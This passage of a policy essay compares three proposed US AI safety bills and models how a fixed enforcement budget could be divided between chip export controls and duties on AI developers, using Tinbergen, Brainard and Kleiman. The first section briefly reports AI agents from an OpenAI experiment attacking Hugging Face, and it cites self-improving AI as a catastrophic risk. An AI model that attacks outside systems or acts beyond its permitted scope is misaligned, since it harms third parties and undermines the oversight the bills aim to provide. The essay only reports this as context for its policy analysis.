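By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three ways to put such duties into law.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What else it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards; names AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
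| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Such a rule could have covered agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, if evaluators had tested them before OpenAI ran its experiment. The draft would also let regulators limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute, so the government might be able to ration compute at home as it does abroad through export controls.

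More ambitious testing needs more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. If five companies each finished a major model every two months, evaluators would have 30 a year to examine. A shortage of testers would force officials either to delay safe models or to approve models they had barely examined. Independent testing organisations could share the work, but there are few of them, and a tester that depends on developers for business may hesitate to fail a model. The institute thought that with so few laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent.

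All three proposals would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses BIS. Model testers and export investigators would have separate jobs but answer to the same secretary. Former officials have accused the department's leaders of blocking chip investigations. The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary stop a model's release, but one who wanted to avoid upsetting the industry could decline, just as Commerce declined for months to list Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that Anthropic's bill would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model.

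The SAFE AI Act would provide a partial remedy by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might be able to sue over an attack like the one in July without waiting for the Commerce Department to act. Courts cannot compensate everyone after a catastrophe, but the threat of lawsuits could make companies more careful.

State laws provide another check on Commerce, and none of the three proposals overrides stronger ones. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation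 reported that its successor, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Either draft could have weakened several regulators at once and left Commerce in charge.

Congress has been slow to pass bills on AI developers. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One comprehensive bill stalled despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Chip bills have had an easier route through the annual defence bill, partly because they are aimed at China.

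The November elections may help AI bills pass. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report new Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. But Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require, and many more Republicans in both houses to override a veto. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer in early December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

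Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, developers would need only about a fifteenth as much compute after 18 months.

California may act sooner. On 18 November the state released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It recommended emergency shutdown orders, independent monitors inside AI laboratories and the authority to cap AI's role in improving itself. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the legislature agrees, California could order some of the world's leading developers to stop,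 even though it cannot control chip exports.

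## How to divide a fixed enforcement budget

Controls on chips and duties on developers can each stop things that the other cannot, but a government with a fixed number of posts has to decide how many people should work on each. A small model can help show which facts that decision depends on, though not how well any real control works. All the model's numbers are invented, including its budget of 300 investigators, which is close to BIS's 299 enforcement positions.

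### A violator who has to pass both controls

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a leading AI model and run many copies of it. The group needs both the model's weights and a large number of chips, so the government can stop it by blocking access to either. The probability of stopping the group is 1 − e^(−n/150) if n investigators work on chips, and 1 − e^(−n/300) if they check developers' security instead. Investigators are therefore more effective when they work on chips, but in both jobs each extra investigator adds less than the one before.

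| Investigators on chips | Investigators on security | Chance that the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 86.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 77.7% |

If violators have to pass both controls, and both controls are certain to stay in force, the government should put all its investigators on the more effective one rather than split them evenly, even with diminishing returns. The first 150 investigators on chips stop 63.2 per cent of such groups, so 36.8 per cent get through. Another 150 on chips would stop 63.2 per cent of those, while 150 on security would stop only 39.3 per cent.

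### Controls that someone can switch off

A president can suspend a control, a court can strike it down, or an agency can stop enforcing it. Let q be the chance that a control is off when the government needs it, and assume at first that each control fails independently of the other. Concentrating on chips then stops a share of 0.865 × (1 − q). An even split stops

1 − [1 − 0.632(1 − q)] × [1 − 0.393(1 − q)].

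The table also includes an uneven split, with 240 investigators on chips and 60 on security.

| Chance that each control is off (q) | All 300 on chips | 240 and 60 | 150 and 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| 0.2 | 69.2% | 69.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.3 | 60.5% | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| 0.4 | 51.9% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 43.2% | 45.4% | 45.1% |

Concentrating the staff does better than splitting them evenly at q = 0.3, but worse at q = 0.4. The two cross near 0.35, so an even split makes sense only if each control has more than about a one in three chance of being off. Moving a few people to security is worthwhile at a much lower risk, once q passes about 0.16. A moderate risk of losing the chip control is therefore a good reason to start a small second programme, but not one as large as the first.

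The risk also depends on how long the government needs the control to last. If each control has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending permanently, q is 0.1 after one year, 0.19 after two and 0.41 after five. A government that expects the critical period to be short can concentrate its budget more than one planning for a decade.

A larger budget makes splitting more attractive. With 150 investigators, concentrating on chips beats an even split whatever the probability q that the controls fail. With 600, an even split does better once q passes about 0.06, because 300 people on chips already stop most violators and another 300 would stop few more. If Congress doubles the enforcement staff at BIS, that strengthens the case for spending the next appropriation on something other than chip enforcement.

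The results so far are for controls that fail independently. If a single decision switches off both, as when the Trump administration withdrew the whole AI Diffusion Rule, the second control provides no backup. At q = 0.3, concentration then stops 60.5 per cent and the even split 54.4 per cent. Concentration leads by the same ratio at every value of q below 1, because the shared failure reduces both results by the same proportion.

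Most pairs of controls probably share some causes of failure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one decision removes both controls, and that otherwise each has a 25 per cent chance of failing independently. Each control is then off 40 per cent of the time, as in the row for q = 0.4. The even split beat concentration in that row, but here concentration leads by 51.9 to 50.3. The value of a second control depends on the chance that it still works when the chip control has failed. Before funding one, a government should therefore find out who could switch it off, and whether the same person could switch off the chip control.

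### A violator who can choose between routes

A Chinese company can either buy chips or rent them, so the government stops it only by blocking both routes. Suppose the second control is now checks on rentals, and that these are as effective as the security checks were. An even split of staff blocks both routes with probability 0.632 × 0.393, or 24.9 per cent. Putting all staff on chip sales stops no one, because every company rents instead.

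The best division in this case is about 135 investigators on chips and 165 on rentals, but it stops the company only 25.1 per cent of the time, which is so little better than an even split that an even split is good enough. The answer changes if a failed attempt exposes the company and it gets no second try. The company will then choose the route where it is less likely to fail, so the government should make the two equally risky. With 100 investigators on chips and 200 on rentals, an attempt by either route fails 48.7 per cent of the time. The less effective control needs more investigators here, whereas in the theft example it needed few or none.

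Shared failure also has the opposite effect when violators can choose their route. Each control is useless without the other, so losing both at once is better than losing them at different times. At q = 0.3, the even split stops 12.2 per cent if they fail independently and 17.4 per cent if they always fail together. Putting chip sales and rentals under one law may therefore be sensible, although it would be a poor way to protect a backup.

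In practice, the routes are seldom perfect substitutes, since some companies will not want to send their code to a foreign data centre. If a third of companies would never rent, assigning all the staff to chips would stop 86.5 per cent of that third, or about 29 per cent of all companies. Dividing the staff evenly would still be better, because it would stop 63.2 per cent of that third and 24.9 per cent of the others, or 37.7 per cent of all companies. Assigning all the staff to chips would stop more companies only if most were unwilling to rent.

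### Costs that the model omits

A new control needs lawyers, managers and computer systems before it catches anyone. If the security programme needs 50 people to function, an even split leaves only 100 for inspections. At q = 0.4, the even split then stops 48.5 per cent, less than the 51.9 per cent from concentration, and the crossing point rises from about 0.35 to about 0.72. Overhead like this can easily cancel the benefit of a small second programme. It matters less if the second control can use an existing agency, or if companies do most of the daily checking.

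The model also assumes that investigators stay equally effective over time. People who work on chips every day come to know the resellers and the usual tricks, which favours concentrating the budget. But evaders learn too, and they have plenty of time to study a control that has not changed for years. Evidence from one control may also help enforce the other, since a cloud company's rental records could lead investigators to an undeclared cluster.

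The formulas leave out the burden on lawful users. Extra investigators may delay honest buyers' licences or demand records from small companies. Two controls can make the same customer prove its identity twice, and if each wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest customers, together they will reject almost 4 per cent. A government should count this burden before it adds a control that stops only a few more violators. It should also give more weight to a violator who wants 10,000 processors than to one who wants eight, although the model counts them equally.

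### More than one aim

In the examples so far, the government has only wanted to stop a violator, but most governments want several things from AI policy. In the early 1950s, Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, studied how a government could reach several numerical economic targets at once, such as a level of employment and a trade balance. He described the economy with linear equations and treated the policy instruments, such as tax rates, as unknowns. A government can generally reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments as targets. With fewer instruments it will usually miss at least one target, and with more it can reach them in many ways.

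Suppose a government wants to delay a rival's AI by ten months and prevent twelve accidents a year at its own developers. Each unit of effort on chip controls delays the rival by two months and prevents no accidents. Each unit on developers' duties prevents three accidents and, by making models harder to steal, delays the rival by one month. If c is the effort on chips and d the effort on duties, the government needs

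2c + d = 10 and 3d = 12.

The solution is to spend four units on duties and three on chips. Five units on chips alone would achieve the delay, but no amount of work on chips would prevent an accident at home. This is a reason to use several levers even if none of them ever fails. But two export rules that only slow a rival count as one lever, because neither helps with accidents.

Tinbergen's rule assumes that officials know what each instrument does, that the effects are linear, and that officials can set each instrument freely. All three assumptions are doubtful here. Nobody knows how many months of delay another fifty export investigators would produce. The effects are not linear, because the hundredth investigator usually adds less than the tenth. And officials with a fixed budget can't set each instrument freely, because staff assigned to one are unavailable for the others. The example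 needs seven units of effort, so a government with staff for five must miss at least one target, even though it has the right number of levers. A government can use the rule to see that it needs a lever for accidents as well as one for its rival, but not to decide how many people to assign to each.

### Uncertain effects

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that when officials are unsure what their instruments do, a government should generally use every instrument it has, even if it has only one target. The mathematics is similar to that of spreading money over several risky shares.

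With a single instrument, it is better to aim short of the target, because a bigger action makes any mistake about its effect bigger too. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, calculates how far short for a central bank responding to a fall in demand. The best response, as a share of the response under certainty, is 1/(1 + 1/t²), where t is the instrument's average effect divided by the standard deviation of that effect. A lower t means more uncertainty relative to the average effect. The share is 80 per cent if t is 2 and 50 per cent if t is 1.

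The same reasoning applies to the ten-month delay. Suppose a unit of effort on chips delays the rival by one month on average, with a standard deviation of half a month, so t is 2. The other levers also delay the rival by one month per unit on average, and their errors are unrelated to the chip control's. The table shows the expected squared error, in which a miss of two months counts four times as much as a miss of one.

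| Levers | Effort | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip control, ignoring uncertainty | 10 units | 25 |
| Chip control, allowing for uncertainty | 8 units | 20 |
| Chip control and a less reliable lever (t = 1) | 6.7 and 1.7 units | 16.7 |
| Chip control and an equally reliable lever (t = 2) | 4.4 units each | 11.1 |

Even a much less reliable lever reduces the error and deserves a small share of the effort, similar to the 240 and 60 split in the enforcement model. But if two equally reliable levers always went wrong together, using both would leave the error at 20, the same as with chips alone.

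Williams examined policy instruments whose effects are uncertain partly for the same reason. A central bank can lower interest rates or buy bonds, and both work by making borrowing cheaper. Bond purchases carry all the uncertainty about how people respond to cheaper borrowing, plus some of their own. The bank should therefore lower interest rates as far as it can before buying any bonds. Limits on chip sales and rentals similarly depend on whether a lack of compute slows a developer. If officials are surer how much compute a sales ban removes than how much a rental limit does, they should use the ban fully first. But smuggling adds uncertainty specific to the sales ban, so the advice to leave the second instrument unused until the first is exhausted does not apply exactly.

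Brainard's argument rests on assumptions that fit AI enforcement poorly. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes Brainard's model as a single linear equation with random policy coefficients, and notes that it omits how the economy changes over time. The squared error also treats doing too much as just as bad as doing too little, whereas a government that stops more smugglers than it planned has usually done better. The equation also leaves out people's efforts to evade a policy. A smuggler who sees more checks in Malaysia can move to Thailand, which changes the effect that officials were trying to estimate. Finally, chip controls are often at risk of being suddenly withdrawn, which looks more like switching a policy instrument off than misjudging its strength.

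Economists also disagree about how much caution uncertainty requires. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which uncertainty reduced the best response by only 2.5 per cent. In a 2002 study, uncertainty about how long inflation would persist could justify a stronger response. A similar argument may apply to AI methods and model weights, which governments can hardly recall once they have spread. If officials don't know how long the harm will last, a strong early response may be safer than a cautious one.

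In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) studied policies with several targets and instruments. They proved that with more than one target, doing nothing gives the best guarantee against the worst case, because the instruments may push in unhelpful directions. They still recommend acting on the estimates, but less strongly than one would by taking them at face value. With one instrument, the worst-case expected loss from this cautious rule is at most 10.4 per cent above the lowest that any rule can achieve.

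They also prefer estimates that are noisy but right on average to ones that are precise but biased. Penalty totals are precise but biased, because they mostly reflect large companies that settle. Surprise inspections of randomly chosen data centres would give a rougher figure for missing chips, but probably a better one for deciding where to send investigators.

### Enforcement that deters

The enforcement model assumes that people try to break the rules no matter how likely they are to fail. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report on crime control, considers what happens when people respond to the risk. Its main example is a car park where 1,000 commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a one in ten chance of a ticket, an average cost of $3, which is less than the $10 fee.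 If everyone else parks legally, a single offender is sure to get a $30 ticket. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same attendant, because parking illegally is cheaper on average only when more than 300 drivers do it.

Three more attendants would raise the risk to 40 per cent and the average cost to $12, and they could leave once drivers had started to obey. But one attendant can achieve the same result by ticketing from the front of the car park. Drivers in the first 100 spaces are then certain to pay, so they stop parking there illegally, and the attendant can move further back. Announcing the plan makes it work faster. According to Kleiman's summary in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), he and Beau Kilmer later showed mathematically that concentrating on some offenders until they comply, then moving on to others, can have the same lasting effect as a temporary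 increase in staff.

When deterrence is added to the enforcement model, a small difference in the chance of failure can have a large effect. Suppose criminal groups give up if their chance of failing is above 80 per cent. The even split leaves that chance at 77.7 per cent, so no group gives up. Putting 242 investigators on chips would deter them all and leave the other 58 free for other work. If groups gave up at 60 per cent, 138 on chips would be enough. The government should therefore concentrate its investigators until it has deterred most violators, then reassign those it no longer needs there. For example, BIS might announce that it will check every shipment of more than 1,000 AI processors to one country, do so until resellers there comply, and then move to the next country.

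Kleiman's method orders the work within one control, so it does not by itself favour chips over other levers. An AI regulator could use it just as well, by examining one kind of safety report thoroughly each year. The method also assumes that offenders notice the pattern, care about the penalty and do not coordinate. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, the lone attendant could not cope.

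Chip smugglers may break each of these assumptions. The maximum BIS fine is twice the value of the shipment. In principle, a more than one in four chance of paying it should deter a smuggler who expects a profit of half the shipment's value. But a shell company that its owners can abandon will never pay. Smugglers may not notice secret investigations, and if officials threaten listings but do not make them, everyone will learn to ignore the next threat. One large buyer can also order from dozens of resellers at once, which is the kind of coordination that overwhelmed the attendant.

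The commuters' only alternative was to park legally, while a deterred smuggler may rent chips or buy them in smaller lots. *Strategic Enforcement*, a law review article, explains that when officials pursue only the worst offenders, others may keep reducing their violations to avoid standing out, until they reach a level that officials ignore. If BIS ignored shipments of fewer than 100 processors, a buyer assembling a cluster of 10,000 would need more than 100 separate deliveries, which would be slow and hard to hide. But BIS would also ignore a criminal buying the one server needed to run a stolen model.
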